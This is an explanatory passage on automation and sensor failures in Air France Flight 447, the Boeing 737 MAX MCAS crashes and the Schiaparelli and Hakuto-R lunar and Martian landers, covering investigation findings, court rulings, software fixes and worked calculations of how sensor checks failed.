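- Pilots had usually practised responding to stall warnings at low altitude, where they applied full thrust and held the nose up.

These are all inferences from the recordings. The first fits the timing well, but the recordings don't show which of the others mattered most.

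### A warning that stopped in the stall

The vanes that measure the angle of attack line up reliably with the airflow only when it is fast enough. The A330's designers therefore made the computers treat all three vane readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. This also silenced the stall warning, preventing false alarms when the aircraft was moving slowly.

The rule was based on the assumption that an aircraft in flight would never have such a low measured speed. But at an angle of attack above 40 degrees, the air comes from far below the direction in which the pitot probes point, so they measure much too little pressure even without ice. The computers then discarded the large angle readings, although these were correct and the aircraft was in a deep stall. The warning stopped after 54 seconds.

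When the pilot pushed the stick forward, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid again and the stall warning came back. The correct action therefore set off the alarm, and pulling back again could silence it. There were exceptions to this pattern, as the BEA linked two of the warning's ten returns after 2 h 11 min 45 to a nose-up input.

Nobody can know how much this misled the crew, because they never mentioned the stall warning to each other. They had failed to act on it for the 54 seconds before it stopped, so the 60-knot rule doesn't explain why they stalled, though it may help to explain why they didn't recover.

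The blocked probes disabled the stall protection and, for a few seconds, also weakened the stall warning that was supposed to replace it. The warning sounds at an angle of attack that depends on the Mach number. At Mach 0.8, this trigger angle is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle, but when ice made all three probes give a low Mach number, it rose to about 10 degrees. According to the BEA, one of the first brief warnings should have lasted two seconds longer, and another should have sounded at 2 h 10 min 17 but did not.

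### Thirteen other flights

The BEA examined 13 other cases in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The cases came from five airlines, and four were Air France flights. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law, though in one case the change of law was temporary. The stall warning sounded in nine. The longest continuous loss of a valid speed was three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on Flight 447.

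All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flying limits. The pilots mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended. The aircraft's altitude varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet after a stall warning.

However, the investigators found no sign that any of these crews had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, even the steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. Nobody switched off the flight directors or quickly set the recommended thrust. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly, and two of those thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed. The crews came through safely because they made only moderate changes to the flight path and the ice cleared, which is consistent with the simulation of Flight 447.

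A TAM flight in November 2003 came closer to disaster. Ice blocked at least two probes, and when the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. For four minutes the forces on the aircraft swung between almost twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero, yet its altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The first reaction on Flight 447 was similar, but the response to the stall warning was very different.

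The study can't show how often such an event ends in a crash. The BEA left out several known cases because it had too little information about them, and some recordings lacked important measurements.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. In her account, designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, including responsibility for abnormal conditions. Otherwise, the operator watches a machine that rarely needs help. Manual skills fade without use, and someone who has only been watching knows less about the current state of the process than someone who has been controlling it. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over a process that is probably already in trouble, which requires more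 skill than usual. Operators of more reliable automation therefore get less practice and need more training.

The co-pilot at the controls of Flight 447 had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If the autopilot usually came on as early as it did that night, he flew very few of those hours by hand, and almost none of that hand-flying would have been at 35,000 feet in alternate law. He had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. That is within the range Koopman allows a robotaxi's remote assistant just to understand a complicated scene.

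Lack of practice only partly explains why the crew didn't use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, since all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on the problem within the previous 15 months. Practice also helps only if it resembles the real event. Pascal Weil, who represented Air France at the appeal trial, said the airline had the means to provide high-altitude training but had sincerely believed it was unnecessary, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

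Bainbridge's argument has more trouble explaining the 13 other crews, who kept control after a similar handover even though they had the same kind of automation and presumably similar habits. The BEA's account does not include how much hand-flying they had done, so it can't show whether practice made the difference.

Flight 447 also suggests that when automation leaves people the hardest cases, the difficulty can lie in recognising what to do rather than in doing it. At first the pilots needed to make almost no control inputs, but they had to recognise this amid alarms, false speeds and unfamiliar controls. An operator who has spent hours watching may lose some manual skill, and may also lack the feel for normal flight needed to recognise when to do very little.

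Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea from automation to training, procedures and design. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse. The 60-knot rule is a good example, because it was meant to prevent false stall warnings but removed a true one.

### Who was responsible

The BEA lists six events that led to the accident. The first is a temporary disagreement between the speed readings, probably because of ice. The other five concern the crew: the control inputs, the failure to connect the lost speed readings with the right procedure, the late and insufficient correction of the flight path, the failure to recognise the approaching stall, and the failure to diagnose the stall itself. The bureau investigates to improve safety and says it does not apportion blame, but Airbus and Air France relied on pilot error in their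 defence.

Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and a Paris court acquitted both companies in April 2023. The acquittal did not clear them of negligence. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that the court criticised Airbus for not having the type of probe replaced, for not combining airlines' reports to assess the wider risk, and for giving pilots less detailed alerts than the aircraft was sending to engineers on the ground. The court also criticised Air France for not reminding its pilots of earlier incidents. But the judge held that a "probable causal link" between these failings and the deaths was not enough for a conviction.

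On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal. It convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) records in its summary of the judgment. Its list of faults, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), contains four by Airbus:

- The cockpit display did not give a message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
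- Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It classed the loss of airspeed as "major" instead of "hazardous", which kept the European regulator from ordering corrective action and prevented the grounding of the aircraft.
- It was slow to inform airlines about the danger from ice crystals.

The court found two faults by Air France. Its training was missing or unsuitable for this situation, and it made too little use of its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each of the six faults contributed to the deaths in an indirect but certain way.

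The two courts therefore agreed that the companies had been negligent, but differed over whether better information and training would have changed what the pilots did. The evidence on this is mixed. The pilot who was not flying announced the loss of the speed readings after 11 seconds, so he might have learned little from a message about the cause, although it could have directed him to the checklist. Experts told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The BEA, as quoted by Lacagnina, was much more doubtful, saying that at that stage only an "extremely purposeful crew" that understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

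Both sides can also use the 13 other flights as evidence. Those crews survived without applying the procedure, which makes it harder to say that poor preparation caused the crash. But none of the 13 crews applied it, so the fault probably isn't in the individual pilots, and the companies had reason to know that their training wasn't working.

The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). She added that nothing could be held against the pilots, who had gone as far as their abilities allowed. The technical evidence does not require clearing them completely. One can accept that the companies prepared the crew badly and still regard more than three minutes of mostly nose-up inputs in a stall as a serious error.

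Airbus (2026) announced the same day that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. It said that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at those stages, and that it wants the legal questions reviewed. The point about the prosecutors is now somewhat weaker, because they appealed against the acquittal and asked for a conviction in the second trial. Air France also said it would appeal, and Newsday (2026) reports that it also cited the earlier decisions in its favour.

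The Court of Cassation will examine whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, but will not reconsider the facts of the crash. It may uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial (Airways, 2026). No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

### Changes after the crash

Air France replaced the probes across its fleet after the accident. It had earlier postponed this while it waited for a recommendation from Airbus, and had only inspected the probes more often, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster* (2026). Probes that tolerate more ice block less often, but all three are still exposed to the same weather at the same time.

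Regulators also changed the rules for airspeed sensors, according to Newsday, but analysts cited in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) said the crash had not led to major technical changes.

More of the response concerned people, and several of the BEA's 41 recommendations covered initial and recurrent pilot training, more realistic simulators, the relief of the captain during long flights, and the design of cockpit displays. Others dealt with how airlines and manufacturers learn from incidents and, after a two-year search, with flight recorders and the transmission of flight data. Pilot training changed as a result of the crash. Airbus also introduced a stall recovery procedure, and the appeal court later counted the lack of one in 2009 as a fault.

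## Boeing 737 MAX: a flight control function that read one sensor of two

The Qantas and Air France A330s took three measurements of each important quantity and compared them. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, but a flight control function called MCAS used only one of them on any given flight, without comparing the two. False readings from a single vane set off MCAS on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the aircraft for 20 months and explained the fault and the repair in its account of the review (FAA, 2020).

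### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. Near a stall or in a tight turn, engines in this position make the control column lighter to pull than the regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down, which made the column feel heavier. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

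MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed, a single command could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could override MCAS with the switches on the control wheel that trim, or adjust, the stabiliser. They could also disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches. Pulling the column moves only the elevators, which cannot hold the nose up if the stabiliser has moved too far.

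Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so repeated commands added up. Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, and if the angle of attack still read high, the next command came five seconds later. With a vane stuck at a high reading, MCAS would therefore issue only one command unless the pilots used the trim switch, and each correction they made would trigger another.

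### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on one of its MAXs after faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees. Aviation Today, summarising the Indonesian investigation, reports that Xtra Aerospace in Florida had most likely miscalibrated the sensor during a repair a year earlier. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate, and Xtra said the revocation did not indicate that it was responsible for the accident. The standard installation test would have revealed the error, but investigators could not confirm that mechanics had performed it properly.

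On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran throughout, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew stopped it with the cutout switches. They continued to Jakarta and reported some of the faults after landing, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

The aircraft took off again the next morning, 29 October, as Flight 610 to Pangkal Pinang, with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude, so the captain's readings, which relied on the left vane, were wrong. Soon after take-off, his altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570.

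MCAS first acted about two minutes into the flight, when the crew retracted the flaps. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, and then retracted them at 06:25 local time. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS, so they had no way of knowing that extending the flaps disabled it.

Over the next five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and the pilots trimmed it up again each time. The recorded trim stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units, where one unit is about one degree of stabiliser movement. At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The trim was at 5.4 units when the next command began:

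| Start of command | MCAS trims nose down | Trim after command | First officer's pull on the column | First officer then trims nose up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | not given | 1 second |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds | 5 seconds in total |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

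In these four rounds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. The captain had usually held the trim switch for several seconds at a time. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the flight data recording ended at 06:31:54.

The crew was also dealing with messages that the two airspeeds and the two altitudes disagreed, and that there was a fault in the system that gives the column its feel. At one point a spoken warning announced low airspeed while the first officer's display showed about 318 knots. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer could not find at first. He started reading it ten seconds before the series of 21 commands began, and was still working through it more than two minutes later. Air traffic control also gave the crew six new headings during the series.

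That checklist was a reasonable response to the messages, but it did not include the cutout switches. They were in the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, a problem the crew never identified. The word "runaway" suggests continuous movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots trimmed. The FAA later widened the checklist's description of a runaway to include any stabiliser movement inappropriate for the flight conditions.

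### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. This time the left vane's reading went wrong shortly after take-off. The pilots had guidance that the Lion Air crew had lacked, because four months earlier the FAA had ordered a revised procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. They used the cutout switches, which left a hand-turned wheel as the only way to move the stabiliser. The faster an aircraft flies, the more force the wheel can require. The pilots could not trim by hand, so they turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

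### The pilots in the hazard analysis

Boeing had rated the failure in which MCAS moves the stabiliser when it should not as "major", one class below "hazardous", because it expected pilots to counter the movement with the trim or cutout switches. According to Aviation Today, this rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the possible causes of the failure in more detail. As the MAX neared completion, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit on stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees.

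The usual limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, compared with one in a billion for a catastrophic one. Suppose a vane gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. The failure is major if the crew recovers and catastrophic if they crash, so to keep crashes within the stricter limit,

1/100,000 × share of crews who fail to recover ≤ 1/1,000,000,000

This allows at most one crew in 10,000 to fail, so the "major" rating depended on an assumption about pilots' reliability, even if nobody wrote down a number. Three crews faced the failure, one on the flight from Denpasar and the other two on the flights that crashed. Three is a tiny sample, but if only one crew in 10,000 failed, the chance that at least two of three crews would fail is about three in 100 million.

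Pilots also had to respond quickly. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists faulty assumptions about response times among the causes of the crashes. It describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS will have moved the stabiliser by 0.8 degrees if a pilot reacts after three seconds, and by its full 2.5 degrees if the pilot takes ten.

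The same assumption probably explains why Boeing did not test repeated activation. If a pilot fully reverses each command, every activation starts from the same position, so repeated activations are no worse than one. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5, each activation leaves the aircraft another degree out of trim, or four degrees after four activations. The last minute of Flight 610 followed this pattern. Pilots were also unlikely to face the stabiliser movement without other problems, because the vane that triggered MCAS also triggered the stick shaker and made the captain's speed and altitude readings wrong.

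In Boeing's favour, the cutout switches worked, and the Denpasar crew used them without knowing that MCAS existed. After the first crash, the FAA gave this flight a lot of weight and concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could handle the failure using existing procedures. It relied on the revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. But one success shows only that recovery was possible, and the crew in the FAA's only other case at that point had crashed.

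Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification complied with the regulations. The committee's majority staff, who wrote the report, saw this as evidence against the regulations, since a compliant model had crashed twice in less than five months. Their conclusion is persuasive here because the rules let a wrong assumption about pilots lower a failure's rating, and the lower rating removed the need for the analysis that might have exposed the mistake.

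### The alert that did not work

Boeing intended every MAX to have an "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which appears when the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. However, the display software enabled the alert only on aircraft with an angle-of-attack gauge, which Boeing sold as an option and most aircraft lacked. The House committee found that Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and postponed fixing it.

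The alert was not connected to MCAS and could not have stopped it. On Flight 610 it would have added one more message to a crowded display, although it would have identified the actual fault. It might have helped more the night before, when the Denpasar crew could not report the alert because it did not appear. Only the maintenance tasks associated with it would have led mechanics to the bad sensor.

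### The repair

In November 2020 the FAA approved new software for the MAX. It changed MCAS as follows:

| | Original software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Readings used | One vane | Both vanes |
| Vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees | No comparison | Turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight |
| Pilot trims, then releases the switch | New command after five seconds | At most the unused part of the first command |
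| Reset | Release of the trim switch, or a low angle of attack | A low angle of attack only |
| Total movement from repeated commands | No effective limit | Stops while the column alone can still keep the aircraft level |

Boeing chose a threshold of 5.5 degrees because working vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage can briefly differ by a few degrees. The difference must also last for a set time before the software turns MCAS off. The 21-degree difference on Flight 610 would have been well above the threshold.

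Smaller errors can pass this comparison, so the software then takes the middle value of the two current readings and its previous result. If one vane is steady at 3 degrees, the previous result was 3, and the other vane swings between 1 and 5, the middle value remains 3. Two vanes are therefore enough to filter out an oscillating signal. A vane that always reads 5 degrees too high is harder to handle. If the true angle falls from 8 degrees to 2, the good vane reads 2, the bad vane reads 7, and the previous result was 8, so the software uses 7. The limits on repetition and total movement reduce the harm such an error can do.

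The review also found a very unlikely computer fault that could move the stabiliser and would have required a timely response from the pilots. Boeing therefore made the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other's trim commands. The FAA now required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. It also required a working disagreement alert on every MAX, new pilot training, and a test of both angle-of-attack sensors before each aircraft returned to service.

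### When switching off is safe

When the two vanes disagree, the software cannot determine which one is right, so its only safe option is to stop using both. If each vane goes wrong once in 100,000 hours, comparing them turns MCAS off about once in 50,000 hours. Airlines accept losing MCAS more often in return for far fewer wrong commands.

Turning MCAS off makes sense if the aircraft can manage without it for the rest of the flight. MCAS matters only near a stall or in hard manoeuvres, where airliners do not normally fly. Boeing and the FAA tested how the MAX stalls with MCAS on and off and found its behaviour acceptable both ways. If the software turns MCAS off, the pilots see a warning light that requires no action. Without MCAS, the aircraft doesn't meet the rule on column feel, so Boeing could not remove it permanently, but the risk of flying without it for the rest of one flight is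 small.

An automatic landing in thick fog is different because the system may have to keep working for the last few seconds above the runway. Engineers call a system fail-safe if, after a fault, it can stop without causing harm, and fail-operational if it can continue. A fail-operational system usually needs a third reading or some other way to identify the faulty one.

The new MCAS continues with one vane only if the other vane's electrical circuit breaks, because the computer can detect the break and discard that vane's reading. MCAS then runs without a comparison, as it did before the crashes. The FAA accepted this because a second independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could cause only one MCAS command.

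That argument holds only if the failures are independent, and ice can affect both vanes. In August 2026 the FAA proposed a directive for 737 vanes after frozen vanes on MD-90s caused false stall warnings (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*). If both vanes froze at similar angles, the 5.5-degree comparison would not detect the fault.

### A calculated angle of attack

The new software stopped a faulty vane from triggering repeated MCAS commands, but the vane could still trigger the stick shaker and corrupt one pilot's speed and altitude readings. In December 2022 the US Congress required a further source of angle-of-attack data. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that this was part of a deal that let the FAA certify two new models, the 737-7 and 737-10, without requiring a more modern crew-alerting system. In return,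 every MAX must eventually have a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, at Boeing's expense.

A synthetic angle is one that software calculates from other measurements. In steady flight with the wings level, a simple estimate is:

angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − angle of climb

This method could have identified the faulty vane on Flight 610. At 06:23:04 the aircraft's nose was 3 degrees up and it was climbing at about 1,500 feet per minute, or 15 knots. Radar had just shown a ground speed of 322 knots, so the angle of climb was about 2.6 degrees. Subtracting that from the nose angle gives an angle of attack of about 0.4 degrees. Sixteen seconds earlier, the left vane had read 18 degrees and the right vane −3, so the estimate points clearly to a fault in the left vane. It ignores wind and bank, but an error of a few degrees would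 not matter with the vanes 21 degrees apart.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a system that relies heavily on how a healthy vane should behave. Five monitors check each vane. After take-off, for example, the reading should return to near zero as the aircraft gains speed. A vane struck by a bird may jump to a very high angle and lose its heating current. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the display shows the pilots whether the left or right vane has failed. If a false reading gets past the monitors, the pilots can silence the stick shaker with a new switch that Canada's regulator had demanded.

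Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them. This is good evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of failure that have already happened, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones. The spikes on Qantas Flight 72, for example, followed a pattern that Airbus's engineers had not considered.

The FAA certified the 737-7 in August 2026 and the 737-10, with the enhanced system, on 20 October. The law's deadlines, set out in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), run from the 737-10's certification. From October 2027, new MAXs must have the system to receive an airworthiness certificate, and those already in service must have it by October 2029 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Until then, airlines may keep flying existing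 MAXs with the 2020 repair alone.

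## Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R: landers that misjudged their height

The repaired MCAS can switch itself off when its two sensors disagree, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A spacecraft coming in to land can't do the same with its height tracking, because it needs height data until it reaches the ground and nobody on board can take over. If a measurement conflicts with the computer's own estimate, the software has seconds to choose between them.

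Two landers crashed after their software handled such a conflict badly. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost Schiaparelli on Mars in October 2016, and the Japanese company ispace lost Hakuto-R Mission 1 on the Moon in April 2023. Each lander's altimeter was measuring the distance to the ground correctly.

### Schiaparelli: one second of rotation

ESA built Schiaparelli to test a landing technique for a later rover mission. A heat shield and then a parachute would slow the craft, and nine thrusters would fire for about 30 seconds to bring it almost to a stop two metres above the ground. A radar measured the distance to the surface. The craft's gyroscopes measured only how fast it was turning, so the computer had to work out its attitude, the direction in which it pointed, by adding up their readings from a known starting attitude. For example, a craft that turns at 10 degrees per second for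 three seconds has turned 30 degrees. An error in any reading stays in the total until something corrects it.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the craft began to swing back and forth roughly two and a half times a second. One gyroscope reached its measurement limit, about 187.5 degrees per second according to Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*. The measuring unit then set a saturation flag to signal that the true rate was beyond its range. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the craft was turning steadily at the maximum rate.

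That is a reasonable approximation for a brief moment. The project's engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, long enough to add 2.8 degrees of rotation, but it lasted about a second. *EXOMARS 2016*, the published report of ESA's inquiry, gives the attitude error as 165 degrees (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), which takes 0.88 seconds to build up at 187.5 degrees per second. In that time the craft had swung back and forth about twice, and the software had counted all of it as a turn in one direction. The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli then hung almost straight below its parachute while its computer calculated that it was nearly upside down.

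The gyroscope was not broken. The unit's accelerometers recorded a matching rotation, and later tests showed that the unit worked normally under such forces. A second gyroscope of the same model would probably have reached its limit too.

The attitude error did no harm until the radar came on. A radar beam measures distance along its own direction, so the computer has to convert this into a height:

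height = measured distance × cos(angle from the vertical)

At 14:46:38 UTC the central beam measured a distance of 4,764 metres. The craft was tilted by about 5 degrees, so its height was about 4,750 metres. The cosine of an angle above 90 degrees is negative, so the mistaken angle of 165 degrees gives a height of about −4,600 metres, far below the surface of Mars.

The software compared the radar data with its own estimate, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had considered only one explanation for such a disagreement, a fault in the radar. They had also reasoned that the craft could not land without the radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway, together with the false attitude. The software had no check to reject a negative height. Tolker-Nielsen adds that the project was constantly short of money, and that pressure to meet the 2016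 launch window had made shortcuts in fault handling possible.

The rest of the descent followed the programmed rules:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The computer triggers the parachute |
| About one second later | The gyroscope reaches its limit |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The computer starts using the radar data despite the failed comparison |
| 14:46:49 | It releases the parachute because the calculated height is below the limit for doing so |
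| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The craft hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The thrusters stopped so soon because the software switched them off when the craft's energy fell below a set value. Low energy normally means that a lander is both slow and close to the ground. For each kilogram of the craft, the energy is:

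energy = gravity × height + speed² / 2

Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, and Schiaparelli was falling at about 79 metres per second. At its true height of 3,700 metres, its combined kinetic and potential energy was about 16,800 joules per kilogram. The calculated height of −3,600 metres gives about −10,200, so the craft appeared to have less energy than one standing still on the surface. The thrusters ran for three seconds, the minimum that their control software allowed. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), the computer then switched on the systems meant for use on the ground, while the craft was still falling.

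### Hakuto-R: a cliff that looked like a fault

Hakuto-R began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It estimated its height from inertial sensors and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder. At first the estimate and the rangefinder's measurements converged, according to SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing.

The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about three kilometres. The rangefinder correctly measured a sudden increase in height. According to ispace (2023), the software had a filter that rejected any altitude too far from the lander's own estimate. The software classed the new reading as a sensor fault and excluded the rangefinder's data from then on.

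Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the filter was there "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". That was a sensible purpose, because a rangefinder that really had failed could also have caused a crash.

Without the rangefinder, the lander carried out its whole braking sequence too high. When its estimated height reached zero, it was upright and descending at less than one metre per second, as planned for touchdown, but it was still about five kilometres above the ground. The rest of the descent would have taken more than 80 minutes at that speed, and the lander ran out of fuel long before then. It then fell freely and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

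In its account, the company does not explain how a three-kilometre discrepancy at the rim became a five-kilometre error. Uncorrected inertial estimates drift, which may explain part of the difference.

### A gate with numbers

The settings of ispace's filter are not public, but made-up numbers show how a gate can reject a correct reading. Suppose a lander estimates its height as 2,000 metres just as it crosses a cliff, and the ground drops by 3,000 metres. The rangefinder now correctly reads 5,000. The filter applies the same test as in the earlier example with a robot's heading, with the same limit of 10.83. If the rangefinder's own error is negligible, the outcome depends on the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) that the filter assigns to its estimate:

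| Standard deviation of the estimate | Squared difference / variance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3,000² / 100² = 900 | Rejects the reading and stays at 2,000 m |
| 500 m | 3,000² / 500² = 36 | Rejects the reading and stays at 2,000 m |
| 1,000 m | 3,000² / 1,000² = 9 | Accepts the reading and moves to about 5,000 m |

The filter in the first row greatly underestimates its uncertainty, since its estimate is wrong by 30 times the standard deviation. Waiting does not help much, because the reading and the estimate fall together as the lander descends. The difference stays at 3,000 metres, and the filter keeps rejecting the correct reading. The gate widens as uncertainty builds up. If the standard deviation grows by 5 metres every second, it takes 162 seconds to reach 912 metres, which is enough for the gate to accept a difference of 3,000 metres. But a lander descending at 20 metres per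 second would reach an estimated height of zero after 100 seconds. On Hakuto-R, even a widening gate would not have helped once the software had stopped using the altimeter.

A standard deviation of 1,000 metres would handle the cliff correctly, but no threshold can distinguish a cliff from a sensor fault when both produce the same numbers. Suppose there is no cliff, the lander really is at 2,000 metres, and the rangefinder has failed and reads 5,000. The filter receives the same two numbers as before, so it gives the same results. The first two settings are now right, and the third makes the filter accept a false height that would cause the lander to brake much too late.

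### Accepting and rejecting surprises

The two crashes differ in what the software did with the altimeter:

| | Schiaparelli | Hakuto-R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct measurement | Radar distance to the ground | Laser distance to the ground |
| Wrong estimate | Attitude | Height |
| What the software did | Used the radar distance with the wrong attitude | Discarded the laser distance |
| Calculated height | Below zero | Zero |
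| True height at that point | About 3.7 km when the thrusters stopped | About 5 km |

Schiaparelli's software accepted a wrong rotation rate, while Hakuto-R's rejected a correct height. Making software stricter with surprising readings to prevent a crash like Schiaparelli's would make one like Hakuto-R's more likely, and making it more lenient would have the opposite effect.

Changing the radar threshold alone would not have saved Schiaparelli. With a looser threshold, the software would have accepted the radar data sooner and, because its attitude estimate was wrong, calculated a negative height sooner. With a stricter threshold and no time limit, the craft would have continued without a usable radar height. The software needed to reject the gyroscope's data, or at least check which of its two inputs was wrong. The designers of both landers had prepared for a faulty altimeter but not for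 a faulty estimate.

### What the simulations left out

Nobody can rehearse a landing on Mars, so ESA's project depended on a computer simulation of the whole descent. The project ran the simulation many times with random variations in the conditions, a standard method that NASA also uses. The simulated parachute opened much more gently than a real one does at twice the speed of sound. The model left out the canopy's sideways movement as it fills and the rapid changes in its area. The inquiry concluded that the changes in area alone could explain the violent swinging.

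More simulation runs would not have helped, because every run used the same parachute. One run did show a rotation of more than 150 degrees per second, and the gyroscope's limit was only about 25% higher. The engineers considered this margin sufficient and did not plan for saturation. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the same parachute opening with its own model and found many cases beyond the limit. NASA's wind tunnel tests and earlier flights also suggested that the limit could be exceeded, so other engineers already had the missing knowledge.

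The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but that test would not have reproduced the forces Schiaparelli met at Mars, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound, where those forces are much weaker. On the ground, engineers could not feed realistic motion into the gyroscope while it was connected to the navigation software. Nobody tested the gyroscope at its limit after delivery, so the false figure of 15 milliseconds also went uncorrected.

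Tolker-Nielsen writes that if that figure had been right, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have found the other weaknesses. ESA would then have used the same poor parachute model and omitted the same checks in its rover mission, with a successful landing as evidence that the design worked.

Hakuto-R's problem came from a change of route. ispace originally planned to land at Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but moved the landing site to Atlas after a major design review in February 2021. Ujiie said the company did this to get the most out of the mission for itself and its paying customers. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace chose the new site only about a month before the December 2022 launch, and that its simulations used real terrain but had concentrated on the old site. The company accepts that the simulations did not adequately cover the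 ground along the new approach.

A filter that rejects sudden changes in height is fairly safe over a plain, but the same code is dangerous over a crater rim. The software in effect depended on flat ground, and choosing a new landing site removed that condition. ESA needed a better model of its parachute, but for ispace, rerunning the existing tests along the new route might have been enough. Draper, an American engineering company, had written the software, but ispace took the blame because it had set the requirements.

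### Plausibility checks and a way to carry on

ESA's inquiry recommended that landing software check its results against what is physically possible. Its examples include these:

- A lander's height above the ground cannot be negative.
- The height cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second.
- During the final descent, the vertical acceleration cannot exceed gravity.
- The attitude must be plausible. Schiaparelli's radar was receiving echoes from the ground, so the craft could not have been upside down.
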